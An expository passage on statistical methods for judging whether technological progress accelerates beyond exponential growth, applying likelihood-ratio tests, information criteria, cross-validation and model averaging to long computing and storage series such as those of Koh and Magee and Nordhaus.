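All these checks assume that an observation can fall below the curve as easily as rise above it. This isn't true in a record series, because each point must exceed the one before. Suppose, in logarithms, the fitted curve rises by 0.10 per year and the current record lies 0.5 above it. A machine built the next year can enter the series only if it is more than 0.4 above the curve, and machines of typical quality can't enter for five years. The residuals of a record series are therefore correlated even if the quality of individual machines varies independently, and the dates of the observations depend on the errors.

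Records can also rise without any progress. If a technology never improves and the quality of its machines varies only by chance, about 4.5 of the first 50 machines will set a record on average, counting the first. With normally distributed quality, the record rises by an average of about 1.5 standard deviations over the first 10 machines and only 0.7 over the next 40. This slowdown bends the series downwards, so it would hide acceleration instead of creating a false appearance of it.

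Uneven coverage can have the opposite effect. Suppose historical sources list one machine a year in the early decades and 50 a year in recent ones, and that the logarithm of their performance has a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of 50 machines will then perform about three times as well as a typical one. If coverage improves late in the series, some of this factor of three will look like acceleration.

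M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, reduced the problem by using percentiles. They took the 99th percentile of each capability in each year (or the 1st, where lower is better) from about 1.74 million records of electronic components, required at least 40 observations a year, and kept the best value reached to date. In their detailed study of 29 capabilities, 77.8 per cent of the episodes of rapid improvement lasted only one year. Over three-year periods that began with such an advance, the first step accounted for an average of 79.3 per cent of the total logarithmic gain.

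The second figure partly reflects how they chose the periods, because each had to begin with a large gain, of at least 26 per cent. Still, the short episodes suggest that frontiers often advance in steps. When they do, the residuals from a smooth curve jump up at each advance and then drift down until the next one, unlike normally distributed noise. Nagy and colleagues assumed normal errors for their records, as most analysts do, so their confidence intervals don't account for this pattern.

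### Random walks that look like curves

Nagy and colleagues use a covariance under which performance eventually returns to the curve after a lucky or unlucky period. But a breakthrough that puts a technology above the curve might leave it there permanently, if later improvements build on the new level.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared these two ideas for technologies whose costs fall exponentially. In the usual regression, the logarithm of cost in year t is

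y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

where μ is the average yearly change and the error e(t) affects only that year. In a random walk with drift, each year instead starts from wherever the last one ended, so y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t), with n(t) as a random shock. Adding up the years gives

y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)

In a random walk, every past shock is still present in the current level. The average trend is the same straight line in both models, but a random walk can wander away from it for decades, and part of that wandering may look like a smooth curve.

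Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. At each possible past date, they estimated μ from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. Under the model, the average squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m. The τ term comes from new shocks, which would remain even if the analyst knew μ exactly, and the τ²/m term comes from the error in estimating μ.

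The actual errors grew at about this pace but were larger than a simple random walk predicted. To match their size, Farmer and Lafond had to let each shock carry over partly into the following year's change:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t − 1)

Here v(t) is the new shock, and θ = 0.63 gave the best match. They found little sign of heavy tails.

This is good evidence that shocks accumulate in technology costs generally, but weaker evidence about any one series. Many of the series had only 15 or 20 observations, too few for the standard tests of whether a series is a random walk. Farmer and Lafond therefore had to pool the series and use the same θ for all of them, though they doubt that θ is the same for each.

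Their figures for solar panels show how easily a random walk can look like acceleration. Over 34 years of data, cost fell at an average rate of 0.10 per year, and the yearly changes had a standard deviation of 0.15. Performance per dollar is the inverse of cost, so it grew at 0.10. If the underlying rate stays constant and θ is 0.63, average growth in the first and second halves of such a series will still differ by chance, and the difference will have a standard deviation of about 0.07. In roughly one such series out of six, growth speeds up by at least that much. An increase from 0.065 to 0.135, for example, cuts the doubling time from 10.7 years to 5.1.

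With independent errors of 0.15 around a fixed line, the growth rates fitted to the two halves would differ by only about 0.01. So the same observed speed-up could be overwhelming evidence of acceleration under one error model and unremarkable under the other.

### Testing for acceleration by simulation

The analyst can ask directly how often a true exponential would produce as much curvature as the data contain. The method is to create artificial histories in which growth is exponential and treat them exactly like the real one:

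1. Fit an exponential to the real series, with an error model that allows correlated errors or accumulating shocks.
2. Use the fitted values to generate several thousand artificial series with the same dates. For a record series, generate all the individual machines first and then keep only the records.
3. Fit a hyperbola to each artificial series by the same procedure as for the real data, and note λ.
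4. Count the share of artificial series in which λ is at least as far below 0 as in the real one.

A share of 2 per cent means that an exponential with this kind of noise would seldom look so curved, but if the share is 30 per cent, the curvature is no reason to reject the exponential.

Farmer and Lafond used the same approach for a different question. They simulated their whole set of technologies 10,000 times, repeated all the forecasts on each simulated set, and compared the errors with those from the real data. With θ = 0.63, between 16 and 21 per cent of the simulated sets deviated from the theoretical distribution by more than the real data did, depending on how they measured the deviation. With θ = 0.25, the share was about 1 per cent or less, so they rejected that value.

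The reliability of such a test depends on the noise assumed in step 2. Suppose that growth in a 34-year series like that for solar panels was faster by 0.10 in the second half than in the first. About 8 per cent of exponential histories would speed up by at least that much with accumulating shocks and θ = 0.63, but practically none would with independent errors around a fixed line. Correlations also tend to look weaker than they are in short series, because the fitted curve follows some of the slow wandering. The analyst should therefore repeat the test with larger values of ρ or θ, or borrow a value from other technologies as Farmer and Lafond did.

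It also helps to run the simulation with an accelerating curve, to see how often the test detects the acceleration. With the noise in solar-panel costs, the growth rate would have to rise by about 0.18 between the two halves of the series, for example from 0.01 to 0.19, for a test at the 5 per cent level to detect it in four out of five simulated histories. Few technologies change that much in 34 years. Longer series make acceleration much easier to detect, because chance differences between the halves shrink while a steady acceleration accumulates. If the growth rate rises by the same amount every year, doubling the length of the series makes the increase between the halves 2.8 times as large relative to the noise.

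## Scoring rival curves: likelihood ratios, information criteria and cross-validation

An analyst who has shown that growth accelerates must still choose among several accelerating curves. This requires weighing how well each curve fits against how many parameters it uses.

### Why R² cannot choose

In a series with a strong trend, the total variation is so large that almost any rising curve accounts for nearly all of it and has an R² close to 1. An exponential fitted to noise-free values of the introduction's divergent curve at years 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 has an R² of 0.99, even though the true curve goes to infinity in year 80 and the exponential always stays finite.

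Differences in R² that look negligible can be strong evidence for one curve over another. Suppose two curves fitted to the same 30 observations have R² values of 0.998 and 0.996. The second curve leaves twice as much squared error. If the errors are independent and normal, the likelihood ratio is 2 to the power of 30/2, or about 33,000 to 1, in favor of the first curve.

Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, used simulations to test how often different measures of fit pick the true curve. They took 26 points on an S-curve, added random noise 2,000 times at each of six levels, and fitted nine kinds of S-curve to every artificial data set. When the noise was 0.2 per cent of the data's range, adjusted R², which is meant to correct for extra parameters, picked the true curve 43 per cent of the time, and a version of the AIC for small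 samples picked it 82 per cent of the time. With noise at 4 per cent, the figures fell to 35 and 49 per cent, even though the points covered the whole S-curve, including its ceiling.

### Testing for acceleration within one family

Two curves are nested if one is a special case of the other. The exponential is the Box-Cox trend with λ = 0, so freeing λ can only improve the fit. The likelihood-ratio test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Its statistic is

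LR = 2(log L₁ − log L₀)

where L₀ is the highest likelihood with λ fixed at 0 and L₁ is the highest with λ free. If growth is really exponential and the series is long, LR follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. It then exceeds 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time and 6.63 only 1 per cent of the time.

In an invented series with one observation a year from year 0 to year 40, the best-fitting exponential has a log-likelihood of 11.0 and the best-fitting hyperbola, with λ = −0.2, has 14.0. LR is therefore 6.0. If the exponential were the true curve, an LR at least this large would occur 1.4 per cent of the time.

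We can test the double exponential in a similar way if we rewrite it as log y = a + b(exp(θt) − 1)/θ. As θ approaches 0, this becomes the straight line a + bt.

The same calculations give a confidence interval for λ. The analyst fixes λ at many values, maximises the likelihood over the other parameters each time, and plots the results as a profile likelihood. The 95 per cent interval contains every λ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 (half of 3.84) of the maximum. If the profile in our example is roughly a parabola, the interval runs from −0.36 to −0.04. This excludes the exponential, but the hyperbola's exponent q could still be from 2.8 to 25. If we hold the growth rate in year 20 fixed, the singularity could fall between about year 53 and year 320.

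The chi-square distribution is a good reference only if the error model is right. Zhou and Sornette, in *A case study of speculative financial bubbles*, compared an exponential with a quadratic exponent for 45 South African stocks and indices. They set aside the standard test because the residuals were not normally distributed and their statistical properties changed over time. Instead, they required the quadratic to reduce the typical residual by more than 25 per cent, a cutoff they chose because the 45 results seemed to form two clusters. But a random walk can also produce an improvement of that size, and the cutoff comes with no estimate of how often. Simulating exponential histories with realistic noise, as in the previous section, provides that estimate.

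### The break-date problem

The piecewise exponential also reduces to the exponential when the change in growth rate, γ, is 0. The break date τ then has no meaning, because every date gives the same straight line. Piepho and Ogutu (2003), in *Inference for the break point in segmented regression*, point out that standard likelihood theory fails for this reason. The fitting procedure tries many dates and keeps the one where chance bends the series most, so LR is larger than expected under that theory.

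Nagy and colleagues compared these two curves with a likelihood-ratio test, counting γ and τ as two extra parameters. They don't state their reference distribution, but the usual choice for two extra parameters is a chi-square with two degrees of freedom, whose 5 per cent threshold is 5.99.

The correct threshold depends on the noise. If shocks accumulate, as in a random walk, a break in the trend is a jump in the average yearly change. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives simulated thresholds for this kind of jump. With one changing parameter, the 5 per cent threshold is 8.68 if the search covers the middle 70 per cent of the series and 9.71 if it covers the middle 90 per cent.

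If the errors are independent around a fixed line, moving the break by a few years hardly changes the fit, so the search is less likely to find a false break by chance. R. B. Davies derived an upper bound on the probability that the best of many such statistics exceeds a given value. For a line with one bend in the middle 70 per cent of the series, this bound gives a threshold of about 6.4. The two-parameter chi-square is therefore nearly right for independent errors but much too lenient for a random walk. An analyst who used 3.84, the threshold for a break date known in advance, could find false breaks up to 19 per cent of the time even with independent errors.

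These searches leave out dates near the ends because a break there would leave too few observations on one side. According to the manual for Stata's *estat sbsingle*, a command that tests for a break at an unknown date, Andrews recommends leaving out 15 per cent at each end unless the analyst has a reason to do otherwise.

The Davies test is available in free software. R Documentation's *Testing for a change in the slope* describes a version that, by default, tests ten possible break dates as if each were known, takes the smallest p-value and corrects it for testing several dates. This version works even in small samples for ordinary linear regressions. The corrected p-value is an upper bound, so the test is slightly conservative.

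*Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold* (Hansen, 2015) uses simulation instead, much like the test for acceleration in the previous section. Hansen fits a straight line to the data and multiplies each residual by a random draw from a standard normal distribution to create artificial data with no break. He then fits both a straight and a bent line to each artificial series and compares the resulting test statistics with the one from the real data.

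Hansen applied the method to 218 years of American data to test whether economic growth slows once government debt passes some share of GDP. The best-fitting bend was at 44 per cent, with a test statistic of 5.66. A chi-square distribution would give a p-value of 0.017 with one degree of freedom and 0.059 with two. The simulated p-value was 0.15, so the evidence for a bend was weak.

The random draws remove any correlation between neighbouring errors, and Hansen warns that the method doesn't account for the time-series nature of the data. For a performance series, the error models from the previous section are safer.

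Andrews and Ploberger (1994), in *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative*, show that the classical argument for the likelihood-ratio test's optimality doesn't apply when the break date is unknown. They derive alternatives with better average power than the test that takes the largest statistic.

### Information criteria

A hyperbola is not a special case of a double exponential, or the other way round, and neither contains a piecewise exponential with a real break. Analysts usually compare such curves with an information criterion. For k parameters, n observations and maximised likelihood L, the three common ones are

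AIC = 2k − 2 log L

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

BIC = k log n − 2 log L

On average, a useless parameter raises the log-likelihood of the fitted data by about half a point, because it lets the curve fit noise. It also lowers the expected log-likelihood of new data by about half a point. AIC corrects for both, and because it multiplies the log-likelihood by −2, the correction becomes a penalty of 2 per parameter. AICc adds a correction for small samples. BIC instead approximates how probable the data are under each type of curve, averaged over plausible parameter values.

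The size of the penalties depends on the length of the series. This table shows the cost of going from five parameters to six:

| Observations | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 41 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

Nagy and colleagues tried both AIC and BIC, with similar results, and preferred BIC for its larger penalty.

If the scores of two curves differ by Δ, the evidence ratio is exp(Δ/2) in favour of the curve with the lower score. A gap of 2 gives a ratio of about 2.7 to 1, a gap of 6 about 20 to 1, and a gap of 10 about 150 to 1. When both curves have the same number of parameters, this is the ratio of their likelihoods. A mistake in the error model therefore affects the evidence ratio too.

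The number of parameters, k, should include those of the error model. With the correlated errors of Nagy and colleagues, a simple exponential has four parameters: α, β, the error variance σ² and the correlation time ρ. The hyperbola and the double exponential have five each, and the piecewise exponential has six. If every curve uses the same error model, leaving out σ² and ρ doesn't change the differences in AIC or BIC between curves. It does change the differences in AICc, which penalizes each extra parameter more than the one before. With 20 observations, the hyperbola's extra penalty over the exponential is 3.6 if k includes all the parameters and 2.8 if it includes only those of the curves.

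The parameter count should also include parameters that the analyst chooses by trial and error. *Parameter estimation of the Solow–Swan fundamental differential equation* compares 29 growth models with different exponents. It counts the error term as a parameter but not the best-fitting exponent, on the grounds that the exponent came from a small finite set. But picking the best of 29 values improves the fit almost as much as estimating the exponent freely, so the count should include it. The same applies to an analyst who tries q = 1, 2, 3 and so on and reports the best hyperbola. Break dates are harder to count, because the standard penalties rely on theory that fails when there is no break.

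Correlation also makes the n in BIC ambiguous. In the previous section, 50 yearly observations with a correlation time of five years carried as much information about an average as 5.5 independent ones. BIC's penalty per parameter is 3.9 if n is 50 and 1.7 if n is 5.5, and the formula doesn't specify which n to use.

Often no choice of penalty would help much in telling the curves apart. The introduction's three accelerating curves differ by at most 4 per cent over their first 40 years. With 41 yearly observations and independent errors of 0.2 in the logarithm, the true curve's log-likelihood would on average be at most 0.8 higher than that of either rival, which corresponds to an evidence ratio of about 2 to 1. An analyst would need more than 150 independent observations in the same 40 years to expect a ratio of 20 to 1, and somewhat more if the rival curves were fitted to the data.

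### The Vuong and Cox tests

An evidence ratio doesn't show whether one curve's lead is larger than chance would produce. The economist Quang Vuong proposed a test for this in *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses* (1989). For each observation, let dᵢ be its log-likelihood under the first curve minus its log-likelihood under the second. The test statistic is

V = √n × (average of dᵢ)/(standard deviation of dᵢ)

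If both curves are equally far from the truth, V approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. Distance here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood lost by using a curve and its error model instead of the true distribution.

Suppose there are 25 observations, and dᵢ has an average of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The first curve's total lead is 3.0, so with equal numbers of parameters the evidence ratio is 20 to 1. But V is only 1.2, and chance would give either curve a lead that large 23 per cent of the time. With the same average and standard deviation, V would need about 67 observations to reach significance at the 5 per cent level. The two results differ because the evidence ratio assumes the error model is correct, whereas V uses the actual variation in dᵢ and is low if the lead comes from a few points that happen to favour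 the first curve.

One weakness of the test for performance series is that it assumes independent observations, so the analyst should at least calculate dᵢ from the one-step errors described in the previous section. The test also becomes unreliable when the two curves are almost the same, because dᵢ and its standard deviation are then both close to zero. This can happen with hyperbolas and double exponentials when growth is close to exponential, since both can then approach the same straight line.

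Shi (2015), in *A nondegenerate Vuong test*, measured how serious this can be. One simulation compared two equally good regression models, one with 15 variables and the other with 1. A Vuong test that should have found a difference 5 per cent of the time found one 31 per cent of the time, even with 1,000 observations. Another simulation showed large distortions with 100 observations and noticeable ones with 250. Shi's corrected test removes much of this distortion, but few technology series have even 100 points.

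Both curves may also be wrong. *J- and MJ-Type Tests for Non-Nested Parametric Survival Models* (2026) notes that Vuong's test can't detect this, because it only compares how far the two models are from the truth.

The statistician David Cox had earlier proposed a test that can reject both curves. The analyst assumes that one curve is true, calculates how far its likelihood should then exceed the other's, and compares this with the actual difference. The analyst then swaps the curves and repeats the test, which may lead to rejecting one curve, both or neither. Deaton and Pesaran (1978) extended the method to nonlinear curves in *Testing Non-Nested Nonlinear Regression Models*.

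The usual formulas for Cox's test rely on large samples, and Shi suspects that they have distortions similar to those of Vuong's test. Simulation is safer for a short series. The analyst generates several thousand artificial series from the fitted hyperbola, fits both curves to each, and checks whether the real likelihood difference is unusual among the artificial ones. The analyst then repeats the process with series generated from the fitted double exponential. If the two sets of differences largely overlap, as they would for the introduction's curves, the test will usually reject neither curve.

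### Cross-validation

The analyst can also test each curve on observations not used to fit it. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the analyst removes one observation, fits the curve to the rest, and scores how well it predicts the missing value. The analyst repeats this for every observation and adds up the scores. With many independent observations, the resulting ranking is usually close to AIC's.

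Leave-one-out cross-validation overstates how well a curve forecasts a time series. Predicting a missing value for 1960 from data for 1959 and 1961 is interpolation, whereas the curves differ mainly in their extrapolations. Correlated errors make the missing value even easier to predict. With yearly observations and a correlation time of five years, the two neighbouring errors alone account for 80 per cent of the variance of the missing one. A curve flexible enough to follow these temporary ups and downs will score well on the missing year, but following them doesn't help it forecast 20 years ahead, when the correlation has almost disappeared.

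Forecasting later data is a better test. The analyst fits each curve to the data up to some date, forecasts the observations after it, then moves the date forward and repeats. Farmer and Lafond tested their random walk model this way. Nguyen and Fithian's cross-validation of AI time horizons left out groups of tasks rather than later dates, so it tested their model of task difficulty, not the trend over time. Nagy and colleagues penalized extra parameters but still called their own fits unreliable, because they had tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

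The forecasts should extend as far ahead as the analyst needs to predict, but long forecasts leave few independent tests. If a series covers 60 years, every fit needs at least 30 years of data, and the forecasts run 20 years ahead, there are 11 possible starting years. But the forecasts all fall within the same 30 years, which is only one and a half separate 20-year periods, so a single boom or slump could decide how the curves rank.

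The analyst also needs to decide in advance how to score failed forecasts. A hyperbola fitted to early data gives no forecast if its singularity falls before the target date. The analyst should count that case as a miss, because dropping it would leave the hyperbola's worst failure out of the score.

A curve can score best on this test without being the true one. Suppose we have 20 yearly observations, with independent errors of standard deviation 0.2, and want to forecast ten years beyond the last one. The standard error of the forecast trend is 0.16 for an exponential and 0.55 for a quadratic exponent, because a small error in the estimated curvature grows rapidly with distance. The exponential will therefore have the smaller average squared error unless the true growth rate rises by more than about 0.06 over the 20 years. If the rise is smaller than that, the exponential is the better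 choice for forecasting even though growth isn't exactly exponential.

### Combining curves by weight

When several curves have similar scores, choosing one of them hides the uncertainty. The analyst can instead give each curve a weight

wᵢ = exp(−Δᵢ/2)/Σ exp(−Δⱼ/2)

where Δᵢ is the gap between that curve's score and the best one, and the sum runs over all the curves. Suppose that we fit three curves to the invented series, and that the fitted curves are the ones from the introduction. The log-logistic is the one that eventually levels off.

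| Curve | Log-likelihood | Parameters | AIC | AICc | BIC | Weight from AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | 14.0 | 5 | −18.0 | −16.3 | −9.4 | 39% |
| Double exponential | 13.7 | 5 | −17.4 | −15.7 | −8.8 | 29% |
| Log-logistic | 15.2 | 6 | −18.4 | −15.9 | −8.1 | 32% |

The log-logistic has the best AIC, while the hyperbola has the best AICc and BIC. The hyperbola's weight would be 34 per cent with AIC and 44 per cent with BIC. The scores are so close that every curve has a substantial weight whichever criterion we use.

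The obvious next step is to average the three forecasts, but the hyperbola makes this useless:

| Year | Weighted average | Weighted median | Range of the three forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 680 | 565 | 364 to 1,024 |
| 75 | 410,000 | 10,400 | 2,300 to 1,050,000 |
| 80 | infinite | 32,800 | 4,100 to infinite |
| 120 | undefined | 34 billion | 130,000 to no finite value |

In year 75, 99 per cent of the average comes from the hyperbola, although its weight is only 39 per cent. In year 80 the average is infinite, and would be even if the hyperbola's weight were 1 per cent. After that the hyperbola has no meaningful value. For example, its formula gives −32 for year 120.

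The average becomes infinite earlier than the table shows, because the singularity date is uncertain. If the estimated date is year 80, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is ten years, there is a 2 per cent chance that the singularity comes before year 60, so the average is already infinite in year 60.

The median stays finite as long as less than half of the weight is on curves that have diverged. To calculate it after year 80, we have to count the hyperbola as higher than any finite forecast. If we dropped the hyperbola and rescaled the other two weights, the median for year 120 would fall from 34 billion to 130,000. The range is also worth reporting, along with the share of the weight on diverged curves, which here is 39 per cent from year 80 onwards.

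Forecasting dates instead of performance avoids some of these problems. The three curves reach a performance of 32,800 in about years 70, 80 and 100, which average to a sensible year 83. Averaging dates works only for performance levels that every curve reaches, and the log-logistic never passes 1.1 million.

The weights also depend on which curves are on the list, and they add up to 100 per cent even if every curve is wrong. Adding a fourth curve that is almost identical to the double exponential, with the same score, would raise the weight of that type of growth from 29 to 45 per cent without any new evidence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that hyperbolas aren't the only curves that reach infinity at a finite date, so leaving them off the list doesn't guarantee a finite average.

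## What six long information-technology series show

Nagy and colleagues studied six series that run from punched cards and mechanical calculators to modern disks and supercomputers. They rejected exponential growth in all six but could not tell which accelerating curve should replace it. Later data on computing and storage offer a rough test of the candidate curves.

### Koh and Magee's data

Koh and Magee (2006) assembled the data for *A functional approach for studying technological progress*. They grouped technologies by what they do for the user instead of how they work, and measured three functions, each with and without cost:

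| Function | Performance | Performance per unit of cost | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Megabits per cubic centimetre | Megabits per dollar | Punched cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Transmission | Kilobits per second | Kilobits per second per kilometre per dollar | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Computation | Million instructions per second (MIPS) | MIPS per dollar | Mechanical calculators, then computers with vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

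Dollar figures are in 2004 prices. Five of the six series reach back to the nineteenth century, though with many gaps. Nagy and colleagues kept only record-setting values, so a wrong figure, like the one they removed for a 2001 supercomputer, can also keep genuine later machines out of the series if it is too high.

The six series provide less evidence than six unrelated ones would. A breakthrough in computer design, for example, is likely to raise both MIPS and MIPS per dollar. The two storage series are related in the same way, as are the two transmission series, so the data are closer to three independent cases than six.

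### Rejecting the exponential

Nagy and colleagues replaced Koh and Magee's straight lines with the Box-Cox trend. The estimated shape parameter λ was negative in all six series, and none of the approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals included zero, the value for exponential growth.

Nagy and colleagues calculated the singularity year for each series, but the standard errors were much too large for the dates to mean anything.

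They also rejected the exponential with a likelihood-ratio test against the piecewise exponential, and the result was statistically significant in every series. The second rejection adds less evidence than an independent test would, because both tests respond to the same bend in the same data. The usual significance thresholds for the likelihood-ratio test are also too lenient when the analyst searches for the break date and shocks accumulate.

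### Three curves in a close race

The comparison among the accelerating curves was much less clear. The piecewise exponential had a better BIC than the hyperbola in every series except kilobits per second, even with the penalty for its one extra parameter. With 30 observations, for instance, that penalty is 3.4 points, so the piecewise curve has a better BIC only if its likelihood is at least 5.5 times as high.

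The hyperbola had a better BIC than the double exponential in four of the six series. The two curves have the same number of parameters, so BIC ranks them by likelihood alone. Six fair coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven 69 per cent of the time.

Nagy and colleagues considered the differences in BIC too small to rank the curves clearly. They placed the double exponential third in "a very close race" and said it might still make the best predictions. They expected the piecewise exponential to predict poorly despite its good scores, because more breaks could follow.

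### Nordhaus and the break around the Second World War

The evidence for a break in computing around the Second World War comes from different data, the 253 devices that Nordhaus (2007) compared in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. He set the speed of a person calculating by hand to 1, so one unit of computing power is roughly the ability to add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds.

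Before the Second World War, machines improved on hand calculation slowly. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk needed nine minutes to add a set of figures by hand and a minute and a half with its calculator, which made the calculator six times as fast. An earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), estimated the improvement over the whole century before the war at perhaps a factor of ten.

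After the war, growth was far faster but uneven. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, Nordhaus calculated in 2001 that performance had grown by an average of 55 per cent a year since 1940, by less than 30 per cent a year in the 1960s and 1970s, and by about 80 per cent a year since 1980. These figures also imply a minimum growth rate for the 1940s and 1950s. The table expresses 80 per cent a year as a growth rate of 0.59.

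| Period | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Century before the war | about 0.02 | about 30 years |
| 1940–1960 (implied) | at least 0.46 | at most 1.5 years |
| 1960–1980 | below 0.26 | above 2.6 years |
| 1980–2001 | about 0.59 | about 1.2 years |

Here the growth rate rose, fell and rose again, but on all the accelerating curves that Nagy and colleagues fitted, it can only rise or stay constant. An analyst can still fit a smooth curve by treating the slow decades as correlated noise, which is one reason the curves are so hard to tell apart.

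Nordhaus had to change his measure of performance partway through the series. For machines up to about 1944, he used the time a machine took to add, because nearly all commercial machines did nothing else. For later machines he used formulas that also included features such as memory and word size, and then benchmark tests. The measure therefore changed at almost the same time as the break.

However, joining the two measures probably did not cause the break. A bad join would make the series jump once, but it would not keep the growth rate high for the next sixty years. Nordhaus's estimates of total progress since manual computing range from 1.7 trillion-fold to 76 trillion-fold, depending on the standard. Spread over the years from 1940 to 2001, that range changes the growth rate by only 0.06, compared with a jump from 0.02 to more than 0.4.

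### How much depends on the early points

We can also use Nordhaus's figures to check roughly how much of the acceleration in computing comes from before 1940. If we drop the earlier data and assume steady growth within each period in the table, the growth rate averages about 0.39 from 1940 to 1970 and 0.48 from 1970 to 2001. The increase is at most about 0.09, and it would be smaller if growth in the 1960s and 1970s was well below 30 per cent.

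An increase of 0.09 could easily be chance. If computing had accumulating shocks as large as those in solar-panel costs, exponential growth would speed up by at least that much about one time in twenty, and larger shocks would make this more common. When the pre-war century is included, the growth rate rises by a factor of about twenty. So most of the evidence against a constant exponential in these data comes from the slow progress of mechanical calculators.

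The slow progress was real, so this isn't a reason to discard the early machines. But Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers had built only 160 calculating machines by 1860 and 1,500 by 1890, compared with 910,000 by 1920. The early part of any such series depends on a handful of devices, and an error in one could change λ noticeably.

Fitting the Box-Cox family also turns a single break in the growth rate into a singularity. One example is a noise-free series, with one value per decade, that grows tenfold between 1840 and 1940 and then by 55 per cent a year until 2000. Its growth accelerates only in 1940. The best-fitting hyperbola (by least squares on the logarithms) has a λ of about −0.09 and goes to infinity around 2008. Its R² is 0.94, against 0.73 for a single exponential.

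An analyst who tried only these two curves would correctly reject the exponential, but might then conclude that performance would become infinite within a decade. The piecewise exponential would fit this series perfectly. It therefore matters that Nagy and colleagues went beyond the Box-Cox family. For the same reason, the negative λ in all six series is much stronger evidence for some kind of acceleration than for a hyperbola.

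### Joining punched cards to disks

Every one of the six series passes through at least three technologies, so changes of leader could explain some of the acceleration.

Storage may be an example. Nagy and colleagues mention that the writer Kevin Kelly believed in a constant long-run exponential and illustrated it with the density of successive magnetic media. If Kelly was right about magnetic media, most of the acceleration in the storage series must come from joining them to punched cards at one end or optical disks at the other. The series would then show one or two changes of pace instead of continuous acceleration.

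Koh and Magee had a good reason to join the technologies. People who store records care how much fits on the shelf, not whether the bits are holes or magnetised spots. For the same reason, a forecast of storage in general should not assume that today's medium will last. But the joined series can't show that progress in storage speeds up further progress. Testing that would require checking whether growth rates also rise within each medium.

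### The case for constant exponentials

In *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, slides for a Santa Fe Institute workshop, Magee (2008) still reported evidence of exponential progress in more than 40 long series, with growth rates from about 1 to 45 per cent a year. He described them as "noisy" exponentials and argued that we should expect this pattern if engineers build on existing capability, because the speed of improvement is then proportional to the current level. This proportionality is the assumption that λ is 0 in the Box-Cox equation.

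Magee also argued against logistic curves, noting that one fitted to Gordon Moore's original data on transistor counts levels off below 10,000, while the actual count had reached about a billion by 2008. This is evidence against a logistic curve in performance itself, but a log-logistic curve is harder to rule out.

He was less convincing about the long run. He claimed that Moore's 1965 prediction agreed with the previous fifty years of progress in computing, and argued from this that the prediction was not simply self-fulfilling. By Nordhaus's account, those fifty years include 25 years when calculators barely improved, followed by a sudden acceleration. Moore's rate can't match both halves of that period, though it may match the second.

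The exponential view has persisted. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) describes a consistent body of evidence that individual technologies improve at constant yearly rates over the long term. Its list of supporting studies includes Koh and Magee (2006), whose data Nagy and colleagues used to reject that hypothesis, and Nordhaus (2007), who reported a major break. A constant growth rate may still be accurate enough for a ten-year forecast even if it is wrong over 150 years, and many of the technologies managers want to forecast have only a few decades of history.

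### Forecasting rules tested on 62 technologies

In 2013 Nagy and colleagues published a test that they were already preparing in 2011. It compared forecasting rules on 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates and scoring them against later data.

The two main contenders, Moore's Law and Wright's Law, fitted past data equally well, according to the expert quoted in MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology*. This comparison tested whether to forecast from time or from cumulative production, so it doesn't settle the choice between a hyperbola, a double exponential and a piecewise exponential.

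Wright's Law suggests another possible source of acceleration. It states that cost is proportional to X^(−w), where X is cumulative production and w is a constant. If X grows at a rate g, performance per dollar grows at the rate wg. When g is constant, Wright's Law and Moore's Law make identical forecasts, which helps explain why they are hard to tell apart. If g rises, Wright's Law produces superexponential growth even though w, the technology's rate of learning, stays the same.

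Production growth did speed up in the early history of computing. In Nordhaus's figures, the cumulative number of calculating machines grew at a rate of about 0.04 a year in the 1850s, 0.08 in the 1880s and 0.28 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Yet performance improved only about tenfold in the century before the war, while cumulative production rose more than 8,000-fold between 1850 and 1920 alone, which implies that w was about a quarter or less.

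If w had stayed the same after the war, cumulative production would have had to multiply more than fivefold every year for sixty years to explain growth of 55 per cent a year, which no industry has achieved. Wright's Law with a fixed exponent therefore can't account for the break. Whatever happened in the 1940s, and electronics is the obvious candidate, must have changed how much makers learned from each additional machine or replaced that learning with a different process.

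### Computing since 2011

Doubling times should have kept shrinking after 2011 if growth was hyperbolic or double exponential, but stayed the same if it was piecewise exponential.

The first follow-up found no acceleration. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Rieber and a co-author extended Koh and Magee's series on MIPS per dollar with newer processors and reported that the trend was still exponential after adjusting for inflation. They judged this by looking at a chart, where a mild acceleration over a few years would be hard to see. Computing power per dollar kept growing even though clock speeds had stopped rising exponentially in 2004, because manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip.

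Later studies found a slowdown. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's work from 2007 to 2022, using standard benchmark scores and processor prices. The cost of computing kept falling rapidly, but the decline slowed from the mid-2010s. Performance rose about 100-fold after 2000, a doubling time of a little over three years. That figure is for performance alone, so it isn't comparable with growth in performance per dollar.

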